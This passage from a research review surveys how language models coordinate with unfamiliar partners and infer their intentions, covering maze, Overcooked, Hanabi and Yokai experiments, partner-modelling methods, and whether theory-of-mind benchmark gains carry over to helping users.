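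That is hard because a level-0 program keeps track of 2 numbers, a level-1 program 13 and a level-2 program 37, and different combinations can produce the same few moves. But the histories contain more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. The researchers trained a predictor on other matches against these programs, and its forecast error was 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. That training gave the predictor a big advantage, since GPT-5.4 was encountering the programs for the first time.

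A model that reports a wrong belief may still have more accurate information internally. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read beliefs from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In four of five tasks, such as working out an opponent's hidden card, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' own statements. But these smaller models also have a serious problem using information. Putting beliefs in the prompt didn't consistently raise their payoffs, and acting optimally on the beliefs in their internal activity would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Only people with access to GPT-5.4's internal activity could find out whether it also has more accurate beliefs than it reports.

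### When does the difference matter?

If a model's future partners will be much like the ones it already does well with, Riemer and colleagues are right that the method makes no practical difference. Muchovej and colleagues focus on the other cases, arguing that a model with a real theory of mind should make sensible judgments far outside its training data. This is also a claim about behaviour, which a tester can check by changing the partner or the task, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

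Adapting to a partner who changes strategy does not clearly show understanding, because a model that only follows patterns can still learn the new pattern. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma switched strategy once during the game. The best language model adjusted faster than people did, although people cooperated more in the long run. Only ten people took part, so the comparison with humans is weak, but the result fits the idea that a model can adjust to a change without inferring the reason for it.

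Knowing the reason for a partner's behavior helps a model adapt before that behavior changes. Suppose Ben wants to see every step of the working because he is studying for an exam. When he mentions that the exam is over, an assistant that understands why he wanted the working might ask whether he still does. One that has only learned to write more after a rejection will keep sending full solutions until he complains. A patient user would put up with one or two annoying answers, but a partner who leaves after the first mistake might not come back.

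Testing a model with a new partner can also reveal that its strategy worked only because of one opponent's habits. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct predictions and moves against six kinds of program. One program is easy to exploit because it repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. The trained model averaged +38.3 points as seeker and +33.4 as hider against it. Against the level-2 program, also part of the training, it averaged +1.0 and +0.5, and against GPT-5.4, which wasn't, it averaged −8.6 and −17.5. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have badly overestimated how the model would do against GPT-5.4. There are no matching scores from before the training, so we can't tell how much it changed the model's performance.

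A change of task is even harder for a model. An assistant that has learned to write more whenever Ben rejects an answer has a good rule for maths questions. If he then asks for help with an essay, the assistant can't tell from that rule whether he would prefer corrected sentences or an explanation of what is wrong with them. An assistant that had worked out that he wants to learn would give him the explanation.

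## Can language models cooperate with partners they have never met?

In some settings, language models can cooperate with partners they have never met. The best results come from late 2026, when the strongest models wrote programs that played two simulated games for them and worked well with programs from other models. Results are more mixed when models choose every move themselves, and much of that evidence is older.

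### Teams that have never practised

Researchers were working on this problem long before chatbots, for example in robot football, where a robot may have to join teammates from other laboratories. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) dates the first work to 2005 and credits the formal definition, in 2010, to Peter Stone and colleagues, who called the problem *ad hoc teamwork*. The goal is an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates it doesn't know, on a task to which everyone can contribute.

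Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied a closely related problem, *zero-shot coordination*, in a 2020 paper. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have never practiced together. In ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls one agent and has to accept whatever its teammates do. Work on zero-shot coordination usually assumes that both sides prepared separately, each knowing that it would meet a stranger. They have to play in compatible ways without having agreed on how, like the two people in the corridor who must both step left or both step right.

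### Perfect with itself, hopeless with others

Suppose two agents run a kitchen that serves onion soup and mushroom soup. One agent, the signaller, can see what the customer ordered, and the other cooks. They can't talk, but the signaller can stand on the left or the right of the counter. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

If a developer trains the two together, they will settle on a convention. It could be "left means onion" or "left means mushroom", and both work equally well. The trouble starts when a signaller from one training run meets a cook from another:

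| | Cook reads left as onion | Cook reads left as mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| **Signaller uses left for onion** | +20 | −20 |
| **Signaller uses left for mushroom** | −20 | +20 |

Pairing a policy with a copy of itself, or with the partner it trained with, is called *self-play*. Pairing it with one that someone developed separately is called *cross-play*. Every pair here gets a perfect 20 points per soup in self-play. Now suppose the developer trains six pairs, and three settle on each convention. There are 30 ways to put a signaller with a cook from a different run. The conventions match in 12 of them and clash in 18, so the average cross-play score is

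$$\frac{12 \times 20 - 18 \times 20}{30} = -4$$

For two players, the general formula for the cross-play score of runs 1 and 2 is

$$J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1^{1}, \pi_2^{2}) + J(\pi_2^{1}, \pi_1^{2})\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, the subscript gives the training run and the superscript gives the role. The first term takes the signaller from run 1 and the cook from run 2, and the second term swaps them.

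If the cook reverses its reading of the signal after one wrong soup, the pair loses 20 points on the first soup and earns 20 on each of the next nine, for a total of 160, compared with −200 if the cook never adapts. But if the signaller also switches after a wrong soup, both switch at the same moment and stay mismatched. Two agents that both adapt can therefore fail unless something determines which of them will change.

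### Half a maze each

Language models have an advantage over these cooks because they can talk. Davidson and colleagues, at EPFL and Microsoft Research, tested whether talking is enough for them to cooperate by giving 32 models small mazes on a 6 × 6 grid. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could describe the maze however they liked, but they had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns.

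The researchers also tested each model alone, once with the full maze and once with both half-maps. The second test is the important comparison because it gives the model the same scattered information without a partner. Nearly all the models did reliably worse when a copy of themselves held the other half-map than when they had both halves.

The score is the share of the journey that the pair completed. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair ends up 2 steps from the goal, it gets (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. The table shows results for some of the models when paired with a copy:

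| Model | Average score | Mazes finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone but scored only 1% with a partner. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, did almost as well with a partner as alone, and the study attributes its few failures to the automatic grading. Its performance also dropped little on larger mazes.

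The comparison has some flaws. A model working alone could review its route before submitting it, while a pair's move took effect as soon as both agreed. The prompts also told the models that the game was timed and they should hurry, which may have discouraged them from stopping to explain their maps. And the two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up and explored separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid but the grading couldn't handle. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a drop as large as GPT-4.1-mini's.

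### Rows, columns and who speaks first

Many failures happened because the agents had no shared convention. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) without explaining this, and the second read them as (column, row). The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, so they did not reveal the mismatch. But (1, 2) was an open square for the first agent and would have been a wall under the second agent's reading.

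The first message often determined how well a pair did. When o3 opened the conversation, it set out its map, defined its coordinates, asked for the missing squares and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but didn't propose a system for describing positions. When these two models were paired, they scored 0.77 and finished 52% of mazes if o3 went first, but scored 0.62 and finished 31% if GPT-4.1-mini did. The difference in completion was larger for Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which finished 63% of mazes when Grok-3-mini went first and 18% when it went second.

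After a bad start, o3, the stronger model, could have asked for the other map on its next turn, but it partly copied its partner's style. It still suggested coordinates, but it no longer tried to combine the two maps and planned only a step or two ahead. In a loose sense o3 was adapting to its partner, but this made the pair's results worse, so the best response to a partner may be to behave very differently from them.

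Davidson and colleagues turned this finding into a method they call *relay inference*. They had o3 start the conversation with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with another copy of the weaker one. A single opening message from o3 improved the score substantially. o3 had seen only half the maze, so its message couldn't have contained the solution and must have helped by settling how the two would communicate. When two weak models had begun badly, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

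Trained agents usually do best with copies of themselves, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini went first. A copy of a language model shares its habits, including bad ones such as repeatedly asking for agreement on a move that both agents have already accepted. A good partner may interrupt this loop. A self-play score can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a model will work with others.

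### Longer games with newer models

The models tested in the maze are from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, in a survival game called ALEM. Agents explore, trade, craft tools and fight monsters. Some jobs need several agents to act at the same moment, and others need one agent to start the job and another to finish it within a short time.

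On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed similarly at the ordinary tasks, earning 11.8% and 13.8% of the possible reward. On the tasks that need coordination, GPT-5.4 earned 4.2% and Gemini earned 17.5%. Agents that had trained on the game for a billion steps earned 17.6% on these tasks. A team of three of the researchers earned 22.1% of the total reward in the first 455 steps of a 10,000-step game, while Gemini earned 15.4% over whole games.

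These teams consisted of copies of one model. In early experiments with mixed teams, Tessera and colleagues found that the teams made more progress on ordinary tasks but earned less from coordination than the same models did with their own copies. The coordination result is closer to the usual finding that agents do better in self-play than in cross-play, and is the opposite of Claude Sonnet 4's result in the mazes.

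### Writing the player in advance

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results by having a model write a program to play the game, instead of asking the model to choose moves. The model had up to two hours to write the program, which then played without it.

The model worked in an ordinary coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex, with no access to the internet or the game's source code. It received the rules and could test its program against a copy of that program any number of times, but not against other programs. The researchers told it that the final partner would be a program from an independent run and that it should avoid private conventions. Each run started from scratch with a reworded prompt, and the researchers collected six programs per model.

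The main game was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and each can see only what is nearby. The recipe changes at random, a correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The kitchens come in three kinds:

- In the "Demo Cook" kitchens, a cook can work out the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.
- In the "Grounded" kitchens, an agent can press a button that displays the recipe, at a cost of 5 points.
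- In the "Test-time" kitchens, one agent knows the recipe and has no ready-made way to communicate it, so the pair has to establish a signal during the game.

The table shows average points per game. "Best earlier method" is the highest cross-play score among the six earlier methods that the researchers list.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training: self-play | Ordinary self-play training: cross-play | Best earlier method: cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: self-play | Claude Fable 5.1: cross-play |
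|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

On Test-time Wide, agents from ordinary self-play training score 194 with their own partner and −30 with a stranger. This is an experimental example of the soup-kitchen problem. Fable's programs lose only 13 points from the same change. Their score of 218 equals about 11 correct dishes, compared with about one for the best earlier method.

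Other models scored lower in that kitchen. GPT-6 Astra scored 177 in cross-play, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 in self-play to 120 in cross-play. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored only 4. When the researchers instead asked the models to maximise their self-play score, the models wrote programs with more specialised conventions, and the gap between self-play and cross-play was largest for the most capable models.

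### What the programs do with a stranger

The published code adapts to partners in several ways. One of Fable's cooks tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates its confidence in each around deliveries. Another Fable program, playing the signaller, has three ways to signal the same recipe. It tries the next one if the pot has stayed empty for 20 steps despite a complete signal, or if the cook starts with the wrong ingredient.

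One of GPT-6 Astra's cooks can also recognise a correction. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the cook can conclude that it misread the message, put the unwanted dish aside and start again. Rules like these may stop two partners from repeatedly switching at the same time, because the signaller and the cook respond to different events and wait for different lengths of time.

### Yokai and Hanabi

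The researchers also tried two card games. In Yokai, players secretly look at face-down cards and move them to group matching ones. Coding agents had the best cross-play scores in all three versions. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. With imperfect memory, earlier methods scored almost nothing, while Fable's programs scored 6.9 and Astra's 6.5. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in that version, though over just 25 games.

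In Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, the coding agents did worse than earlier methods on the usual measure. The table gives average scores out of 25 with three kinds of partner. The last two columns give scores with partners from outside the method: bots trained on human games, and a bot that follows the H-Group conventions, a set of rules human players use for giving and reading hints.

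| Player | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with Fable's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The first two rows are neural networks trained by earlier methods. The hybrid is a network that trains by self-play while also learning to match the moves Fable's program would make. It nearly equals the earlier methods on their own measure and clearly beats them with the outside partners. Chirra and colleagues suspect that programs do poorly in Hanabi because rules for updating beliefs over a long series of hints are hard to write, while a neural network can learn to update its beliefs from practice.

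Fable scores 20.25 with the H-Group bot, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. But Fable had read the conventions the bot would use, so the bot wasn't really a new partner. Without the conventions, Fable scores 14.87. That condition is the better test of cooperation with a stranger, and the score is still almost three times that of Off-Belief Learning.

### How much of this is adaptation?

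Most of the cross-play scores come from pairing separate runs of the same model. Chirra and colleagues call good cross-play of this kind "necessary, but not sufficient" for coordinating with strangers. For example, the method in the top row of the Hanabi table gets a nearly perfect 24.43 when paired with its other runs, but only 4.41 with a bot that follows a popular set of human conventions.

The study included some less familiar partners by pairing programs from different models. These mixed pairs still outscored the best earlier cross-play result in every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai tested, and Fable with Astra was the best combination. This is stronger evidence than results from runs of a single model, but all the programs came from language models that were trained on much of the same text and given very similar instructions.

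Two programs can succeed without adapting if both begin with the same sensible guess. In a kitchen where one ingredient is on the left, standing on the left is a natural way to ask for it. One of Astra's signallers starts with a code that matches the layout and changes it only if the cook's response suggests the code isn't working. If most programs start that way, they will often understand each other from the first dish, and the parts of the programs that adapt will hardly run. People also rely on shared expectations, as Chirra and colleagues point out, so this is still a useful kind of coordination. To measure adaptation, someone could pair the programs with a partner that uses the opposite signals and count the wrong dishes before they recover.

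Simple memorisation is a less likely explanation. Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in them. The Claude models the researchers questioned could name all six, but no model could redraw any of them exactly. The researchers designed two new kitchens, where Fable's programs scored 64 and 75 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play training.

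No language model plays the game, and this is the biggest limitation for the question of how language models treat new partners. By Riemer and colleagues' definition, the program is an agent with a policy, and it has functional theory of mind in that game if its regret with a new partner is low. The model showed that it could foresee how strangers might behave and prepare for them, given two hours and many practice games. An assistant talking to Ben, by contrast, has to notice his preferences from a few messages, in a situation that nobody described to it beforehand.

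An earlier 2026 paper by Hayler and colleagues, which shares two authors with the new study, reached a much more negative conclusion. It found that older models, such as GPT-5.2, failed to coordinate even in simple games, both when they chose each action directly and when they wrote a program in one go.

Chirra and colleagues repeated the second kind of test. Astra's programs beat the strongest earlier trained agents in nine of ten games, even when Astra wrote them in a single attempt. Better models therefore explain much of the change. Testing and revising the programs also raised the average cross-play score above that of single-attempt programs in 25 of 30 comparisons. But the new study didn't repeat the test in which models choose each action, so it doesn't overturn that half of the earlier finding.

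### Does training with many partners teach adaptation?

One reply to Riemer and colleagues was that a model trained once, on many different partners, would then be able to adapt to anyone. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, and the result was discouraging.

The ICRL4AHT benchmark also uses Overcooked V2. The learners are small neural networks trained only on this game. They use *in-context reinforcement learning*, which means they are supposed to improve from the record of their own play. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a network on records of another agent improving from beginner to expert with a given teammate, in the hope that the network will learn to improve the same way. Another method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to pick the best action when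 given a sample of play.

The training data covered 80 teammates, all of them products of reinforcement learning. The test teammates were held out and came from four families of hand-written rules, ranging from cooks that do little without help to cooks that can nearly run the kitchen alone. Each teammate kept the same policy for 100 games, which should be plenty of time to learn its habits. The table shows average points per game, including a third method that trains directly for reward:

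| Player | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random moves | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The learners did about as well as random play in the kitchens they knew and worse in new ones. Their scores also stayed flat over the 100 games, so they weren't just slow to start. Longer records of past play and larger networks didn't fix this.

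These averages mostly reflect what the teammate could do alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most independent cooks scored 35 to 40 points even when their partner moved at random. With the least independent cooks, the learners usually scored nothing. In Test-time Wide, the first two methods averaged −18.0 and −23.4 with these cooks, while random play got 0, presumably because a random player rarely delivers a dish there. The main comparison is with random play, not a best response, so it isn't clear how many points a good partner could have earned with those cooks.

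Jing and colleagues conclude that current networks of this type struggle to infer what kind of partner they have. That seems right for the networks they tested, but the largest had only 12 layers, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. A large language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about cooking, signals and people, and it might learn much more from the same 80 partners. Still, the study shows that varied training partners aren't enough by themselves, especially if the people or programs in the test are of a different kind.

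### Working out who the partner is

Older work on ad hoc teamwork often avoids this problem by preparing a list of partner types. PLASTIC, a method from 2017, starts with several known types and a good policy for playing with each. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type as it observes the partner, then follows the policy for the most likely type.

*RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a language model to sort a new partner into one of five types, based on a short description of how the partner behaved at the start of an Overcooked game. A policy already trained for that type then takes over. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the model chose the right type 35% of the time when its prompt included a summary of each type, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding five similar examples from past games raised accuracy to 96%.

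Better identification didn't always earn more points. In another kitchen, Asymmetric Advantage, the language model with examples identified the partner's type correctly 77% of the time and PLASTIC 69%, but the language model averaged 182 points and PLASTIC 201. The difference could be chance, since each result comes from only five repetitions. Some types may also require similar play, so confusing them loses few points, as in the example of the two roads.

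None of these partners was fully new, because each belonged to one of five types that already had a policy. Someone who fits none of the types would still be assigned to one.

### Noticing that the partner has changed

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, use Bayes' rule for something narrower, which is to work out what job the partner is doing right now. Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, has a language model that chooses jobs such as chopping or washing up, and ordinary code that carries them out. A separate tracker, which isn't a language model, estimates the partner's current job:

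$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_{t'}(\psi) \prod_{l=t'+1}^{t} P(a_l \mid \psi)$$

Here $\psi$ is a possible job, $b_{t'}(\psi)$ is its earlier probability, and $P(a_l \mid \psi)$ is how likely the partner's action at step $l$ would be if it were doing that job. Suppose the tracker puts 80% on chopping and 20% on washing up, and the partner then walks towards the sink. If that step has a 10% chance for someone chopping and a 70% chance for someone washing up, the new probability of washing up is

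$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.64$$

The agent also uses the tracker to decide when to drop its current task. If it was confident about the partner's job, but the partner's latest actions would be very unlikely in that job, it stops and prompts the language model for a new plan.

BayesBeliefAgent was tested with 12 unseen partners that prefer different kitchen jobs, and compared with ProAgent, an earlier agent that also plans with a language model but doesn't revise its beliefs in this way. In the kitchen called Open, with GPT-4o as the planner, the two identified the partner's job with almost equal accuracy (79% and 78%). But even when ProAgent had identified the job correctly, it chose or continued an unsuitable task in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

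Models may fail to act on what they know about a partner because they often need a cue to use it. ProAgent was often right about its partner but kept following an earlier plan, and nothing prompted it to reconsider. With one group of partners in Open, adding the tracker's estimate to the prompt raised the average reward from 1,080 to 1,190. Using the estimate only to trigger a new plan raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. The scores vary a lot between games, and the order was different in a few other settings, but the overall pattern supports this explanation.

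An agent could also make new plans constantly. This earned similar rewards with the same group of partners (1,480 to 1,510 points), but took 43 to 169 new plans per game, compared with two for BayesBeliefAgent.

GAMMA or TALENTS, agents trained by reinforcement learning to work with varied partners, scored higher than this approach in seven of the nine settings. In the kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, every agent with a language model as planner scored close to zero. Switching the planner from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 made little difference overall. Goel and colleagues also had to list the possible jobs by hand, so the tracker can detect that a partner has moved from chopping to washing up, but it cannot represent a job that isn't on the list.

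## Do better test scores make a model better to work with?

In the card game Hanabi, models that are better at interpreting their partners' hints also tend to score more points. But when researchers tried four methods of raising two models' theory of mind scores, the models didn't become reliably better at helping with tasks, and real users showed no clear preference for them. So a high test score is a poor reason to expect a model to be good to work with.

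### What static tests do well

Static tests are easier to run than games with live partners, which need working software, a supply of partners and many repeated runs. A static test needs only a list of questions with answers, so Tong and colleagues could put more than 8,000 questions to 22 models. Even *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, which criticises these tests at length, calls them convenient and doesn't recommend abandoning them.

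Static tests are also easier to control, because every model reads the same text and a researcher can change one detail at a time. When Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent and left the rest of the story unchanged, it was clear which detail had caused the model's error. In a conversation, a model's first reply affects what the user says next, so two models may face different situations after a few turns.

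Direct questions also help to locate a failure. Suppose Ben wants to see the working, but an assistant keeps sending him one-line answers. Either it hasn't inferred what he wants, or it has and isn't using that information. These problems need different fixes, and asking the model what Ben wants is the quickest way to tell them apart.

A correct answer can also be enough when a model only gives advice. Riemer and colleagues think advice is usually most helpful when the model has more information than the person it is advising. A static test suits that kind of work fairly well, because the model reads about a situation and gives its interpretation.

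All this makes "broken" sound too strong a word for the existing tests. They could be called incomplete instead, on the grounds that acting well with a partner is just one more ability to add to a long list. Riemer and colleagues reply that this ability is the one that matters when a model is going to act, and that choosing a model by its prediction score could be dangerously misleading.

Both sides have a point. A written driving test is useful even though it leaves out steering, but it shouldn't be the only requirement for a licence. If nearly everyone who passed it could also drive, it would be a cheap and sensible substitute for a road test. Whether a theory of mind benchmark can similarly substitute for testing how a model adapts to new partners depends largely on how closely the two abilities go together in practice.

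### Reading hints in Hanabi

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of link in 14 models. Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so they give each other hints about colours and numbers from a limited supply. Together they try to build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. The group has three lives and loses one whenever somebody plays a wrong card.

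Each game had five players, apparently all copies of the same model. Whenever a player gave a hint, the researchers collected three short statements:

- the reason the player gave the hint
- what the player who received the hint thought the reason was
- what the player who gave the hint expected the other player to think.

After the game, another language model graded how well these statements matched. Players earned a high "first-order" score for correctly working out why a teammate gave a hint, and a high "second-order" score for correctly predicting how a teammate would interpret one. Both scores measure literal theory of mind, while the points from the game measure how well the players acted.

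The correlation with game points was 0.76 for interpreting hints and 0.58 for predicting interpretations. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. But each correlation is based on only 14 data points, one per model, each averaged over 30 to 50 games. By the standard approximation, the 95% intervals are about 0.38 to 0.92 for interpreting hints and 0.07 to 0.85 for predicting interpretations. The link between interpreting hints and scoring points is probably real, but the claim that one skill matters more than the other needs more data.

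Some individual models also show how loose the link is. The table gives all scores out of 100:

| Model | Game score | Interpreting hints | Predicting interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 62.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.2 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.6 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 82.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.6 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 87.1 | 68.3 |

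Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B were almost equally good at interpreting hints, but Qwen3-8B scored three times as many points. Llama's games were also shorter, averaging 17 rounds compared with 24, perhaps because it lost its lives sooner by playing wrong cards. None of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, played well. DeepSeek-R1's score of 30 out of 100 is only 7.5 of the 25 possible points.

A correlation across models also can't show that understanding partners raises scores, because a model that reasons better in general would probably do better at both understanding partners and playing the game. Liang and colleagues also measured theory of mind during the game itself. A player who gives confusing hints makes its reasons harder for teammates to guess and loses the team points, which would create a correlation even if all the teammates were equally good at understanding others. So the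 correlation isn't evidence that a separate set of story questions would predict how well a model plays.

### Raising the score on purpose

An experiment can get around the problem of general ability by raising one model's theory of mind score and checking whether anything else improves. Gong and colleagues did this in May 2026 with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using four methods from earlier research:

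- *Foresee and Reflect* is a prompt that has the model work out the user's underlying goal and likely follow-up questions before it replies.
- *Perspective-taking* is a prompt that has the model estimate what the user knows, wants and is missing, then adjust its reply to suit.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on theory of mind stories with the right answers supplied.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains the model by rewarding right answers to such stories. The researchers could use this only on Llama, because of limits on fine-tuning GPT-4o.

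Other researchers had designed these methods for questions about characters in stories, so Gong and colleagues adapted them by rewriting the prompts to refer to the user. In the training stories, they replaced the main character's name with "I", so a question might be about where "I" think Liam will look for a silver letter opener. This puts the story in the first person, but the model is still answering a question about a story rather than helping someone who needs it.

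The table shows the main results. HiToM is the static test, in its first-person version, and ChatBench measures the percentage of problems answered correctly after a conversation. The next two columns show average emotional support scores out of 10. The last column shows the average rank that real users gave each version, where lower is better. An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise from the original model, and a dagger marks a significant fall.

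| Version | HiToM | ChatBench | MentalChat16K | Emotional Support Conversation | User rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 49.0 | 83.18 | 7.37 | 7.36 | 2.53 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 50.7 | 83.43 | 7.58* | 7.54* | 2.48 |
| Perspective-taking | 51.3 | 82.63 | 7.58* | 7.42* | 2.43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.0 | 83.31 | 7.40 | 7.47* | 2.56 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 33.5 | 71.38 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 3.09 |
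| Foresee and Reflect | 38.8 | 70.98 | 7.39 | 7.50 | 2.97 |
| Perspective-taking | 37.5 | 69.85 | 7.49* | 7.53* | 2.88 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.1 | 69.62 | 7.36 | 7.39† | 2.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 70.81 | 7.38 | 7.39† | 3.08 |

HiToM has no score for reinforcement learning because its questions were part of the training.

The experiment is weak because GPT-4o gained only two or three points on the static test, as the first column shows, which left little improvement to carry over to conversations. On another static test, ToMi, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. The version of Llama trained by reinforcement learning is a much better test case because its ToMi score rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

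### Maths, editing and code

ChatBench turns exam questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning into conversations between the model and a simulated user. None of the methods improved the overall score by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4o gained at most 0.25 points, and all four Llama versions did slightly worse than the original, including the one trained by reinforcement learning, which had gained 20 points on ToMi.

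Moral reasoning was the most promising subject, since it often depends on what people meant or knew. All three GPT-4o versions gained 2.6 to 4.3 points there. Gong and colleagues describe these gains as significant, but in their statistical tests even the largest just misses the usual threshold for significance. The only significant change in any subject was the fine-tuned Llama's 6.55-point fall in physics. With 35 comparisons between versions and subjects, one or two such falls would be expected by chance.

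The researchers also had the models work with simulated users on 100 documents and 100 coding problems, and again found no significant gains. But these tests are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Llama solved roughly a quarter of the coding problems, and at that level a method would need to solve about ten more for the difference to be statistically significant.

The methods did little here, which isn't very surprising, because a model's score on a physics problem depends mostly on whether it can do the physics. Knowing what the user is thinking helps when the request is unclear, but the model can guess wrong. In one conversation, the user wrote only that they had "slapped a bug off". One GPT-4o version replied with five tips, including installing screens and checking for entry points. Another asked whether the user needed help with anything specific, which seems a much better response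 to such an odd message.

### Emotional support

The results were better for conversations about problems such as anxiety and depression. Gong and colleagues used 300 conversations from each of two collections and scored the replies on seven qualities, including listening, empathy and safety. GPT-4o's overall score rose significantly in five of six comparisons. The largest gain on any one quality was 0.49 points for listening, with the perspective-taking prompt.

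Training on theory of mind stories made Llama, a small model, slightly worse at supporting people in distress. Perspective-taking helped a little, but both kinds of training significantly lowered the overall score on one of the two collections. They also lowered the scores for ethical behaviour on both collections, by up to 0.40 points.

The wording of the prompts is a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's more supportive responses than better theory of mind. The Foresee and Reflect prompt includes an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". A model that follows this instruction will probably get higher marks for empathy, whether or not it understands the user any better. A useful comparison would be a prompt with the same tone instruction but no mention of the user's goals or beliefs. The static scores also favor the simpler explanation, because the prompts that helped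 GPT-4o most in these conversations barely raised its HiToM score, while Llama's 20-point gain on ToMi came with no benefit in conversation.

### What real users noticed

Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Half of them used the GPT-4o versions and half used the Llama versions. Each person chose a topic that meant something to them, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round, they saw an unlabelled reply from every version in random order and ranked them from best to worst. The conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

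The prompt-based versions did slightly better than the originals, but the differences were far from significant. Agreement between people's rankings, measured by Kendall's *W* (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. The study had enough people to detect even weak agreement, defined as a *W* of 0.10, so a clear shared preference is unlikely. The Llama version trained by reinforcement learning came first only 11.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the original.

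Gong and colleagues mainly conclude that the improvements are too subtle for people to notice reliably. But agreement could also be low because users noticed the differences and preferred different versions. If half the users loved one version and hated another, while the other half felt the opposite, *W* would be close to 0 even though every user had a strong preference.

The users' comments suggest that something like this may have happened. Some liked replies that acknowledged their feelings before giving advice, while others found such replies long and generic and wanted a short to-do list. People ranked the original GPT-4o best for breakups and the fine-tuned version best for job crises, though these results come from only 12 and 27 rankings respectively. Checking whether each person favoured the same version in all three rounds would be a simple way to separate the explanations.

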